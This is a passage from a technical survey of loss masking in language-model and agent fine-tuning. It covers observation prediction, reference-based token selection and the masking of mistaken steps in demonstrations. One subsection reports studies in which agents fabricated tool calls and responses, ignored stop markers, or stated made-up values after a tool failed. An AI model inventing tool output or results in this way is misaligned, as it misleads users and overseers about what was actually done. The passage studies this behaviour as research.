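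Some of these gaps are small. At 8B, the 3.4-point difference in pass@16 comes from three tasks (24 solved against 21) and is only about twice its standard error, which accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for differences between training runs. The best evidence for ActObs comes from another benchmark, 225 code-editing tasks that neither training stage covered. The 4B model's pass@1 on these tasks after RL was 13.9% with ActObs and 9.7% without, although the ActObs model had scored slightly lower at the start of RL.

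RL often makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already solve while narrowing the range of things it tries. This pattern fits the 8B model trained only on actions, whose pass@1 rose by 3.1 points during RL while its pass@16 fell by 1.1. With ActObs, the same RL raised pass@1 by the same amount and pass@16 by 4.5 points. The ActObs model was about as certain as the action-only model at the start of a command but less certain about the later arguments, flags and file paths. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default memory. An ActObs run started it by raising the memory from 128 to 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence the action-only model did not try in any of its attempts.

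More randomness alone didn't produce the same benefit. Raising the action-only model's sampling temperature until its uncertainty matched that of ActObs changed no score by more than 0.7 points and didn't help it solve any additional tasks.

### What the controls rule out

Zhang and colleagues ran several other versions at 8B to find out where the benefit came from.

- *Observations first, then actions.* The model trained for one pass on observations and then one pass on actions. After RL its pass@16 was 23.6%, the same as with actions only.
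- *Observations for the first 100 steps only.* After RL, pass@8 was 19.1%, against 23.6% when observations counted throughout.
- *Observations only.* The model solved no tasks, whether or not it had first trained on actions.
- *A second pass on actions.* Results before RL were almost the same as after one pass.
- *Observations from other runs.* Before RL, pass@1 fell from 7.9% to 3.7%.
- *Unrelated logs in place of observations.* Before RL, pass@1 stayed at 7.9%.

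The unrelated logs matched real observations in length and format, so they diluted the weight on actions in the same way, but they didn't make the model less certain about its commands. Dilution by the divisor therefore doesn't explain that effect. The version with observations from other runs is harder to interpret. Swapping the observations changes what the model reads as well as what it predicts, so the damage may come from acting on the wrong output. The paper doesn't report RL results for either version, although the advantage of ActObs appears only after RL.

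After RL, pass@8 rose gradually with the loss weight on observations, from 21.0% at a weight of 0 to 21.3% at 0.05, 22.5% at 0.25 and 23.6% at 1, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. The differences between neighboring weights are too small to be conclusive, but the trend suggests that a developer can give up some reliability to solve a wider range of tasks. Before RL, weights of 0.05 and 0.25 barely reduced performance.

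### What training on actions alone does to prediction

On 300 held-out runs, the action-only model, trained with the usual mask, also predicted terminal output worse than the base model did across most of each observation. Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar effect in chat training, where masked prompts became less probable. ActObs predicted observations better than the base model did. Its largest gain was on a fixed phrase at the start of every observation, but it also predicted error messages and other variable text better.

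To trace the cause, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients of the action loss and the observation loss at successive points in fine-tuning. At first the two gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, so a step that improved the prediction of actions also improved the prediction of observations. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 steps, the similarity fell to roughly zero, and training on actions no longer helped the model predict observations. By the end of action-only training, the observation gradient was about 41 times the size of the action gradient, compared with half its size under ActObs.

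A similarity of zero explains why prediction stopped improving, but not why it became worse than the base model's. The size of the observation gradient may explain the rest, because a large gradient could turn a slightly negative similarity into a substantial rise in observation loss. For a small, plain gradient step on the action loss, the change in observation loss divided by the change in action loss equals the cosine similarity times the ratio of the observation gradient's size to the action gradient's. With a similarity of −0.02, which would be hard to distinguish from zero, and a ratio of 41, observation loss would rise by about 0.8 for each unit that action loss fell. This is only an illustration, since the true similarity could be closer to zero and the optimizer rescales each step.

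Worse prediction could matter because an agent needs some idea of what a command will do before choosing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that losing the ability to predict this partly explains why the action-only model gained less from RL. They didn't test this explanation separately from ActObs's other changes.

### Predicting observations during RL

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the prediction loss during RL itself:

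L = L_GRPO(actions) + λ L_prediction(observations)

This doesn't break the rule derived above, because the advantage never multiplies an observation token. In a failed run, the first term discourages the agent's actions, while the second still trains the model to predict the terminal's actual output. The 8B model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of attempts, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. The prediction loss lets the model learn from these failed attempts too.

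With a weight of 0.05, ECHO raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.7% to 5.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.2% to 10.8% for Qwen3-14B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 8B gain could be due to chance, but the 8B model also improved from 54.9% to 63.7% on 100 held-out tasks of the kind it had trained on. Models trained with ECHO predicted terminal output much better, even in runs by a different model. Ordinary GRPO barely changed this ability, unlike the action-only fine-tuning in the ActObs experiments.

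ECHO's benefit depends on the starting model. When Shrivastava and colleagues started from an 8B model already fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert runs, ECHO raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench only from 7.6% to 7.9%. When Zhang and colleagues tried ECHO on their action-only 8B model, pass@1 was lower than with ordinary GRPO (9.6% versus 12.3%), but pass@16 was higher (25.8% versus 23.6%). ECHO seems to help most when the model has seen few terminal runs, perhaps because expert runs already teach some of the same familiarity with terminals.

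The weight on predicting terminal output has to stay small. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Performance stalled or declined at 0.1, and at 0.2 training could collapse into useless runs whose terminal output was easy to predict. This can happen in RL because a change in the agent's behavior also changes the text it has to predict. Supervised fine-tuning can't fail this way because its runs are fixed in advance.

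The prediction loss may change the shared weights so much that the agent's behavior deteriorates, and the reward signal may be too weak to correct it. This is more likely than the agent learning to choose dull commands because they lower its prediction loss. The loss gives no direct credit for choosing them, since its gradient passes through the prediction of the output and not through the choice of command.

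Prediction alone can improve an agent under some conditions. Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8B model, switched off the reward and trained it for up to 100 more steps solely on predicting the output of its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on the familiar tasks, 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 points on another benchmark. On all but the familiar tasks, the researchers had to discard runs with malformed commands. They also reported results from the best point in training, which makes the gains look larger.

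These results look inconsistent with the ActObs controls, where a model that trained on actions and then only on observations solved nothing. The results may differ because training changed the ECHO model less. It started as a competent agent and trained briefly on its own runs, at a tenth of ActObs's peak learning rate.

### Which observations are worth predicting

Terminal output and web pages contain many tokens that no model could predict, such as product codes and random file names. Ordinary cross-entropy, the −log p loss used so far, has the strongest effect on these tokens because it raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p.

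Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use a loss of 1 − p per token instead. The push is then p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Their method also makes three selections:

1. It skips tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.2.
2. It uses only the 75% of turns in which the model was least certain about its action.
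3. It gives prediction more weight on tasks where the agent is doing badly, using one minus the group's average reward as a fraction of the maximum.

The experiments tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each figure is the average success rate over three training runs.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
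| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With the full prediction method | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With cross-entropy as the prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| With observations shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The shuffled and random versions show that the gain depends mostly on matching each action with its real result. Unlike the similar controls for ActObs, these went through RL. The gains were smaller at 7 billion parameters (3.0 and 4.0 points) and on search-based question answering (about one point). The largest gain was on WebShop, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. With GRPO alone, the model had almost no successful runs to learn from.

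Lu and colleagues blame noisy tokens for the failure of cross-entropy, but the high weight on that loss may also have contributed. Under their rule, the weight is close to 1 when most attempts fail, about 20 times the weight that worked for ECHO. The two methods average their losses differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Even so, cross-entropy might have helped here too at a much lower weight.

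Another way to handle unpredictable text is to avoid predicting exact tokens. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) train small models to find security flaws in large codebases. During supervised fine-tuning, they encourage the model to form similar internal representations for observations with similar uses, such as two directory listings with different file names. At all three model sizes tested, this gave a better starting point for RL than predicting the exact output or masking it. File names and search results differ so much between projects that learning to reproduce them may teach the model little about the next project.

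### Does unmasking make agents invent results?

The argument for masking tool output is that training on it makes a model more likely to invent such output, while the argument against masking is that this training helps the model solve more tasks. Both can be right, because the main experiments on ActObs, ECHO and policy and world-model co-training count solved tasks and don't measure how often the model invents output. The first two also measure how well the model predicts real output, but a model could improve on both measures and still be more likely to make up a result.

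Zhang and colleagues point out that deployed agents never generate observations. This is true as long as the software stops the model at the end of each action, runs the command and inserts the real output. In that case, an agent's skill at imitating terminal output does no harm, because the agent never writes that output.

The software doesn't always stop a model from making up a tool's response. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models in a setup with no such stopping rule. Among runs that it classed as semantically wrong, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%. In 469 of these runs, a proprietary model finished without any tool having run. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without making the call. The setup mattered, since one Qwen model called tools in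 61% of its runs here and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A stopping rule can also fail. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about a model that ignored the stop marker and made up the tool's response.

Agents can also invent information after a real tool call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives agents tasks that need an exact value from a tool, then has the tool return something unusable. Some agents state a value anyway. Adding one sentence to the prompt to give the model a named alternative to answering reduced this dishonesty by about a factor of ten.

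The usual mask can't directly prevent that kind of invention, because the made-up value appears in the agent's own answer, where the loss applies with or without the mask. Unmasking observations directly trains only one form of invention, writing a fake observation after the model's own command. It might affect other forms indirectly, since a model that knows what a tool usually returns could produce more convincing false values or be better at recognizing a failed call. None of these studies of fabrication compares models trained with and without the mask, so they don't show which effect is larger.

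The comparison would be simple to run with models like those of Zhang and colleagues, which differ only in the mask. A researcher could remove the stopping rule and count how often each model writes its own observations, then restore the rule, make the tools fail and count the values each model makes up. The researcher could also train a third model on the contents of observations but not on the header that opens them. This model would learn what terminal output looks like without learning to begin an observation itself, much as a chat model can be trained without learning to open the user's turn.

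## Training only on the tokens judged worth learning

In chat and agent training, the mask depends on who wrote each token. Other methods score tokens by how much the model would gain from learning them, and mask those with low scores. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, brought this idea to the pretraining of large language models. They give the example of a document in which a timestamp and a username interrupt a sentence about a farm with 35 hens and 12 pigs. Discarding the document would lose a useful sentence, but training on all of it would teach the model to predict stray timestamps.

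### Four kinds of token

To see which tokens a model learns, Lin and colleagues continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's loss over time and sorted the tokens into four groups.

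| Loss during training | Definition | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Drops by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Stays low | Changes by 0.2 or less and ends no higher than average | 51% |
| Stays high | Changes by 0.2 or less and ends above average | 11% |
| Rises | Grows by more than 0.2 | 12% |

Loss fell noticeably on only about a quarter of the tokens. The model had little left to learn from another half. On many of the rest, the loss kept fluctuating, and most of these tokens came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

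### Excess loss

A high loss can mean that a token is worth learning or that nobody could predict it. To tell the two apart, Lin and colleagues use a reference model, a second, fixed model trained on a small set of high-quality text. A token's excess loss is the difference between its losses under the two models:

excess(xᵢ) = loss under the model − loss under the reference = log [ p_ref(xᵢ) / p_model(xᵢ) ]

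The software ranks the tokens in each batch by excess loss and trains the model only on the top-ranked ones. It used the top 60% for TinyLlama and the top 70% for Mistral 7B, a larger model. At 60%, the model would train on three tokens from a batch of five.

| Token | Loss under the model | Loss under the reference | Excess loss | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical term | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
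| A step in a calculation | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A common verb | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Part of a timestamp | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 | No |
| The end of a familiar word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No |

The model gives the mathematical term a probability of 5% and the reference model gives it 37%, so the term is evidently learnable. Both models give the timestamp a probability below 1 in 6,000, so the method treats it as noise.

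The surname of a village's first schoolteacher, taken from an accurate local history, could get the same score as the timestamp. The context gives no clue to the name and the reference model wasn't trained on it, so the loss could again be 9.0 for the model being trained and 8.8 for the reference. The mask would then drop the name too, because the score depends only on those two losses. If the model learned the name anyway and its loss fell to 6.0, the excess loss would become −2.8 and the name would rank even lower. Excess loss ranks tokens by how much better the reference predicts them than the model does, so tokens that the model already predicts better end up at the bottom.

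Keeping a fixed share of tokens is also a problem because the right share depends on how noisy the text is. *Rho-1* keeps 60% of tokens, although only 26% were in the group with falling loss, so more than half of the tokens it keeps probably come from the other three groups. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) avoids a fixed share by masking only tokens with unusually low scores.

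### How much of the gain comes from the reference's data

On nine mathematics benchmarks, TinyLlama averaged 21.6% after ordinary training on OpenWebMath and 38.1% after training with the mask. Mistral 7B's average rose from 55.8% to 66.2%, close to the 68.4% of DeepSeekMath-7B, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. When TinyLlama was trained on a broader mix of 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, masking raised its average on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

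However, the masked models benefited indirectly from data that the ordinary ones lacked. The mathematics reference had trained on half a billion tokens of curated and GPT-written problems and solutions, so its scores, and therefore the mask, reflected that text. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference trained only on OpenWebMath, with scores based on the reference's loss and uncertainty. The best version raised TinyLlama's average on six benchmarks from 21.5% to 24.8%, whereas the average with the curated reference was 44.1%. The scoring rule also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the reference data alone, but it suggests that most of the gain comes from steering the model toward the curated data and only a small part from filtering out noise.

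The advantage also shrank, to 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral, when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the masked and unmasked models on the same 69,000 worked solutions. These figures come from a somewhat different set of tests.

During masked training, the loss on the unselected tokens rose sharply. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this, and found that accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was higher when this loss was higher. But those benchmarks test the subject that the reference model specialized in, so they couldn't reveal any decline in other subjects. The unselected tokens also remain in the input, where noise can still do harm, as Yuan and colleagues found when they corrupted text.

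### Cleaning fine-tuning data

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, applied the idea to supervised fine-tuning, where many tokens in a reply are stock phrases that the model already knows. They fine-tune the base model on 10,000 good examples to make a reference, then score each token by how much its loss fell:

score(xᵢ) = loss under the base model − loss under the reference

*Token Cleaning* ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so a poor example can lose all its tokens while a good one keeps nearly all of them. Its implementation of *Rho-1* keeps the same share of tokens from every example. A second version of *Token Cleaning* splits the data into five parts and updates the reference model after training on each part.

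With 60% of tokens kept, the second version raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 49.9% to 53.0%. About two thirds of the gain came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TyDiQA (questions in a variety of languages). The score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 57.3% to 56.2% as the reference model was updated. Pang and colleagues had predicted something like this from their analysis, in which a reference model that is already good at a task selects useful tokens and improves further, while one that is poor at it selects bad tokens and gets worse.

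*Rho-1* and *Token Cleaning* both need a reference model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, avoid training one by comparing the current model with its own earlier state:

retrospective excess loss = loss under the earlier model − loss under the current model

This is the *Token Cleaning* score with the current model in place of the reference. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the score cannot distinguish between tokens at that point. Loss can also miss tokens that matter to the task, so Qin and colleagues add a second score, the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt. They rescale the first score to run from 0 to 1 within each reply and average the two. Each figure in the table is an average over ten benchmarks. All the masks keep 60% of tokens, except on the 14-billion-parameter model, where they keep 80%.

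| Model | All tokens | Random tokens | *Rho-1* | *Token Cleaning* | *ssToken* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

*ssToken* scored highest on all four models, though it led by less than a point on Qwen-2.5-7B. The older methods did badly on that model, where *Rho-1* scored below ordinary fine-tuning and even slightly below a random mask. Qin and colleagues suspect that the best share of tokens to keep depends on what a model learned in pretraining.

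Later experiments also give mixed results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, fine-tuned models on mathematics and averaged their scores across the target task and general tests. *Rho-1* beat ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B (29.8 against 28.7) but lost on the newer Qwen3.5-9B (53.5 against 54.9). On MATH, the target benchmark, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both models. The paper's own method also deletes prompt tokens and rescores the reply tokens based on the prompt that remains. On Llama-3.2-3B, its advantage on MATH over selecting prompt and reply tokens separately grew from 0.34 to 1.66 points as the share of tokens kept in each fell from 90% to 50%. How useful a token is as a training target therefore depends partly on the context the model can still read.

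Masking too many tokens can be worse than masking none. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), masking 20% of tokens changed Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 46.3% to 45.7%. Masking 40%, the same share as *Rho-1* masked on TinyLlama, reduced it to 35.0%. The two papers used different scoring rules, but the result is a reason to test *Rho-1*'s 40% share on reasoning data before adopting it.

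None of these later papers repeats the pretraining experiment at a larger scale. Lin and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens. They suggested that very large models might learn to focus on useful text without a mask.

### Masking surprising tokens to limit forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task often damages a model's performance on others. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, noticed that the damage was smaller when a model trained on answers it had written itself. Human answers contained more tokens to which the model gave a low probability. They therefore kept the human answers but masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5 under the starting model. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so the rule masked tokens with a probability below 40% (a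 loss above 0.92), which made up 20% to 24% of the total. A similar rule can help protect privacy, since private details are often hard to predict.

The rule nearly reverses *Rho-1*. In the five-token example, it would keep only the end of the familiar word and mask everything else, including the mathematical term. *Rho-1* is meant to find what a model can still learn, whereas this mask is meant to disturb the model as little as possible. Researchers haven't settled on whether to mask easy or hard tokens. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a newer method, T3S, that masks easy tokens the model learns too early. *ESLM* (2025) pretrains on high-risk tokens without a reference model, partly to avoid overlooking rare and ambiguous text.

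Wu, Tam and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Python programming or competition mathematics. The table shows the change in score relative to the original model.

| Model and training task | Other tasks, no mask | Other tasks, masked | Trained task, no mask | Trained task, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2% | +0.4% | −21.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −36.7% | −2.9% | −22.8% | +7.8% |
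| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7% | −0.2% | −2.2% | +3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −14.1% | −0.3% | −17.8% | +6.4% |

The comparison makes the mask look more effective than it is. Ordinary fine-tuning made every model worse at the task it was training on, a sign that something was wrong with the training setup. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) 200 times smaller, unmasked training on programming improved Llama's score on that task by 1.3% and lowered its score on the others by only 1.6%. The mask still did better, with gains of 2.2% on programming and 1.4% on the other tasks, but the gap was much smaller.

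Masking a random quarter of the tokens also worked better than expected. It reduced Gemma's performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, although its programming score still fell by 15.6%. Much of the protection may therefore come from training on fewer tokens, while the choice of tokens matters more for the trained task. The mask also reduced the size of Llama's weight changes from 17.75 to 0.55, which is consistent with this explanation. Such small changes limit forgetting, but they also limit how much the model can learn.

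Masking tokens above the loss threshold keeps the model from learning most new facts. The schoolteacher's surname, with a loss of 9.0, is far above it, and so is almost any name or number the model doesn't already know. The experiments couldn't detect this problem because they trained models on skills the models already had. Wu, Tam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test specialized domains such as medicine or finance, where fine-tuning often has to teach new facts.

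### What the mask inherits from the reference

A mask on user messages depends on the position of a token, whatever the token turns out to be. A mask based on scores depends on the token itself, and this changes what the model learns to write. Let p(x | c) be the share of cases in the training text where token x follows context c, and let k(x, c) be the share of those cases that the mask keeps. The masked loss is lowest when the model predicts

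q(x | c) = p(x | c) k(x, c) / Σ p(x′ | c) k(x′, c), summed over all tokens x′

If the mask keeps the same fraction k of every token's occurrences in a given context, k cancels and the model learns the true frequencies. Otherwise, the model learns frequencies skewed toward the tokens that the mask keeps more often. For example, suppose the writers in a corpus use "so" and "therefore" equally often in some context, and the reference model was trained mostly on textbooks. If the mask keeps 90% of the cases of "therefore" and 30% of the cases of "so", the model learns to write "therefore" 75% of the time, even though nobody chose that style and the data contains no errors. For the same reason, the model learns to produce rare names and minority spellings less often than they appear in the text.

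Developers can also create such a tilt on purpose. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) ranks tokens by how strongly they indicate a loss of safety and masks the highest-ranked ones.

None of these papers directly tests whether a reference's gaps in style, rare topics or minority languages carry over to the model. The closest evidence on style comes from Wu, Tam and colleagues, who measured how similar a model's answers to the same question were to one another. Similarity rose from 20.5 to 40.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 40.8 with the mask, so masking caused almost no further loss of variety. But they ran this test at the very low learning rate, on 100 mathematics questions.

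For languages, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Pang and colleagues replaced their small reference model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger model was better on most of their tests but scored only 21.6% on TyDiQA, against 41.2% for the small one. The model trained with the new mask scored 39.2% on that test, compared with 52.6% with the old mask and 49.6% with no mask. So a reference model's weakness can carry over strongly enough to make masking worse than no masking. The weakness may not be in languages, though. Base models score about as poorly on TyDiQA and improve greatly after a little fine-tuning, which suggests that the test depends heavily on answering in the expected form.

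Evidence from pretraining points the other way. Lin and colleagues report that the mask raised the TyDiQA score by 8.9 points in the general *Rho-1* experiment. That score is an average over many languages, so it could still hide losses in the smallest ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied selection in a language with little training data, but it selected whole examples by the structure of their reasoning. Training on the selected examples led to a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for an equal number of random examples.

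## Masking wrong steps in demonstrations

A successful demonstration can still contain mistakes. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a simulated online store that has to buy a beige bath brush with a long handle for less than $40. The agent opens a suitable product, sees that the brush comes in beige and green, and selects green. It then notices that green doesn't match the request, selects beige and buys the brush.

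Fine-tuning on the whole run would teach the agent both to make this mistake and to recover from it. Write h for everything before the mistake, e for the mistaken step and r for the recovery. Leaving aside the store's replies, which developers mask anyway, ordinary training raises

log p(e | h) + log p(r | h, e)

Step-level error masking removes the mistaken step from the loss but keeps it in the context. The agent learns what to do after the mistake without being trained to make it. Deleting the mistake from the text would be worse, because the agent would then learn to apologize for an error it hadn't made.

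With the mistake masked, the example has no target at that step, so it doesn't train the agent to select beige there. The agent can learn that only from other runs, where the choice was correct.

### Finding mistakes from error messages

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds the mistakes to mask in runs by agents that fix software bugs. Its training data consists of about 18,000 runs by a much larger model. In about 14,000 of these, the repaired program passed every test, and in the other 4,000, the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug. Another model's runs are suitable for supervised fine-tuning, but *What Broke & Why* warns against reusing them in RL, where the update rule assumes that the model being trained generated the attempts.

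The masking has three rules:

1. The software searches the terminal's replies for error messages, using fixed text patterns.
2. It masks the agent's response that led to each error, but leaves the response and the error message in the context.
3. It makes an exception for errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files.

The exception matters because an agent trying to reproduce a bug is supposed to see an error. A typical genuine mistake is a request to view lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file. Tao and colleagues also had the software repair many such requests automatically while the larger model worked, so the mask applies to the mistakes that remained.

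They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. They trained some versions on short runs before long ones. The table shows the share of issues solved.

| Model and order of training | All steps counted | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, mixed order | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8B, short runs first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
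| 32B, mixed order | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32B, short runs first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

A two-point gain corresponds to 10 issues, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so no single comparison is conclusive. Scores are higher with the mask in all four comparisons, which is stronger evidence, but the comparisons are not independent because they use the same test issues.

Why the mask helped is less clear. Tao and colleagues credit it with reducing wrong fixes and failures to find the right code, the most common problems late in training. But they counted these problems only over the course of training and didn't compare the counts with and without the mask. The mask also seems poorly suited to catching these problems, since a wrong edit usually produces no error message. If a test later fails, the exception keeps the step that ran the test in the loss, and the wrong edit stays in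 too. The 4,000 unsuccessful runs probably contain many such edits, yet adding those runs raised the 8B model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%.

Error messages therefore reveal only mistakes that cause a visible failure, which excludes many bad decisions and nearly all false statements of fact. Other projects judge a step by its result or create the mistakes themselves. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains an image-editing agent and counts the loss only on edits that improved the image. Edits that made it worse stay in the context, along with the feedback on them. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) deliberately sends an agent to the wrong part of a video. Since the developers planned the detour, they know which step to mask, and they train the agent on the step that corrects it.

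### Mistakes followed by a written correction

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of their expert runs and let it attempt the tasks from the other half. A larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, judged each action as it happened. When it judged an action wrong, it wrote a first-person reflection on the error and chose a better action. Chen and colleagues kept 708 runs that contained a correction and ended in success. They then retrained the original Llama model on these runs and the first half of the expert runs, masking the wrong steps.

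The table compares this model with one trained on the same runs without the mask and one trained without the 708 runs. Scores are average rewards between 0 and 1. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, the tests include SciWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Test | Mistakes masked | No mask | No correction runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.555 |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.702 |
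| ALFWorld, new settings | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.667 |
| SciWorld, familiar settings | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.656 |
| SciWorld, new settings | 0.660 | 0.576 | 0.541 |

Most of the benefit came from adding the runs. Without a mask, they raised the average by about 0.04, and masking the mistakes added only about 0.01 more. The mask helped on WebShop and SciWorld but reduced the score by 0.10 in familiar ALFWorld settings, a difference of 14 tasks out of 140. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do little harm in ALFWorld, so an agent that has also learned the mistakes explores more widely. This doesn't explain why the models trained with and without the mask tied in new settings, where exploring should help at least as much.

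Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to mathematics problems. Each training example has a first answer, a critique of it, and a revised answer if the first was wrong. They identify wrong first answers by comparing each one with the known solution, so they don't have to rely on another model's judgment. They mask the wrong first answers and train on the right ones, along with all the critiques and revisions.

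On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning without the mask led to lower scores on every benchmark than fine-tuning with it. But even with the mask, fine-tuning reduced the model's average score from 34.1 to 26.5. Later RL raised the average to 39.8, slightly above the 39.0 that the original model reached through RL alone.

The same stage did teach the model to recognize mistakes. After fine-tuning, the 3B model judged its own answers correctly 65.6% of the time, up from 57.0%, and a 7B model improved from 56.3% to 71.7%. These gains are consistent with the idea that a model can learn to recognize wrong answers that serve only as context, but Han and colleagues don't report the same measure for a model trained without the mask.

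### An experiment where the mask made no difference

In an earlier experiment, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) found little need to mask mistakes. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each solution calculates one quantity after another, and the most common mistake is starting to calculate a quantity before its inputs are known.

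Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes of this kind into correct solutions. Before each step, the program had a fixed chance of naming a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet. After each mistake, it wrote a marker meaning "go back", then either inserted another mistake or continued with a correct step. The researchers trained one version of each model on every token and another with the wrong steps masked. The table gives average accuracy across all the test sets.

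| Chance of a mistake before each step | No mask | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Adding more mistakes to the training solutions improved results, even though it left room for fewer problems within the fixed number of training tokens. On one of the hardest test sets, accuracy rose from 78% with no mistakes to 94% with a 50% chance of a mistake. Masking the mistakes changed average accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

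Correct steps were still the most likely ones, so the unmasked models didn't learn to make many mistakes. Suppose a solution could continue with two correct steps or eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples continue with a wrong one. Each correct step then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong step about 6%. A model that chooses the most likely step will choose a correct one.

With a 20% chance of mistakes in training, the unmasked models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. With a 50% chance, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number. In slides for a conference talk, *Physics of LM*, the researchers concluded that masking helps only marginally, and only when the chance of a mistake is at least 50%.

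### Why the results might differ

The "go back" marker may be one reason Ye and colleagues didn't need the mask. It shows the model which steps to disregard, so the model can learn that a mistake and its marker belong together. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the other datasets also identify their mistakes, through error messages, reflections or critiques. At least three other differences could matter.

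- **Repetition.** Ye and colleagues chose wrong steps at random, but a real model tends to repeat the same mistakes. If half of the examples contained the same wrong step and the rest were split between two correct ones, the wrong step would have a probability of 50% and each correct one 25%. The unmasked model would then usually make the mistake.
- **Cost.** In the mathematics problems, a mistake takes a few words and the marker cancels it completely. A coding agent may spend a whole turn on one, out of a limit of 100, and its command may have changed files.
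- **Stage of training.** Ye and colleagues included mistakes throughout pretraining. When they pretrained on correct solutions only and introduced mistakes during LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy didn't improve significantly with or without the mask. Fine-tuning all the weights did work, but it took about as much training as pretraining.

None of these experiments varies the conditions one at a time, but together they suggest that masking is most useful when demonstrations repeat the same serious mistakes and matters little when mistakes are varied and easy to undo.

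### Wrong tokens as targets and as context

The experiments so far compare masking a mistake with training on it. Neither option changes the mistake's role as context, which Yuan and colleagues measured separately. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary web text and trained GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on 9 billion tokens. The wrong tokens came from two sources:

- A *random replacement* could be any token in the vocabulary.
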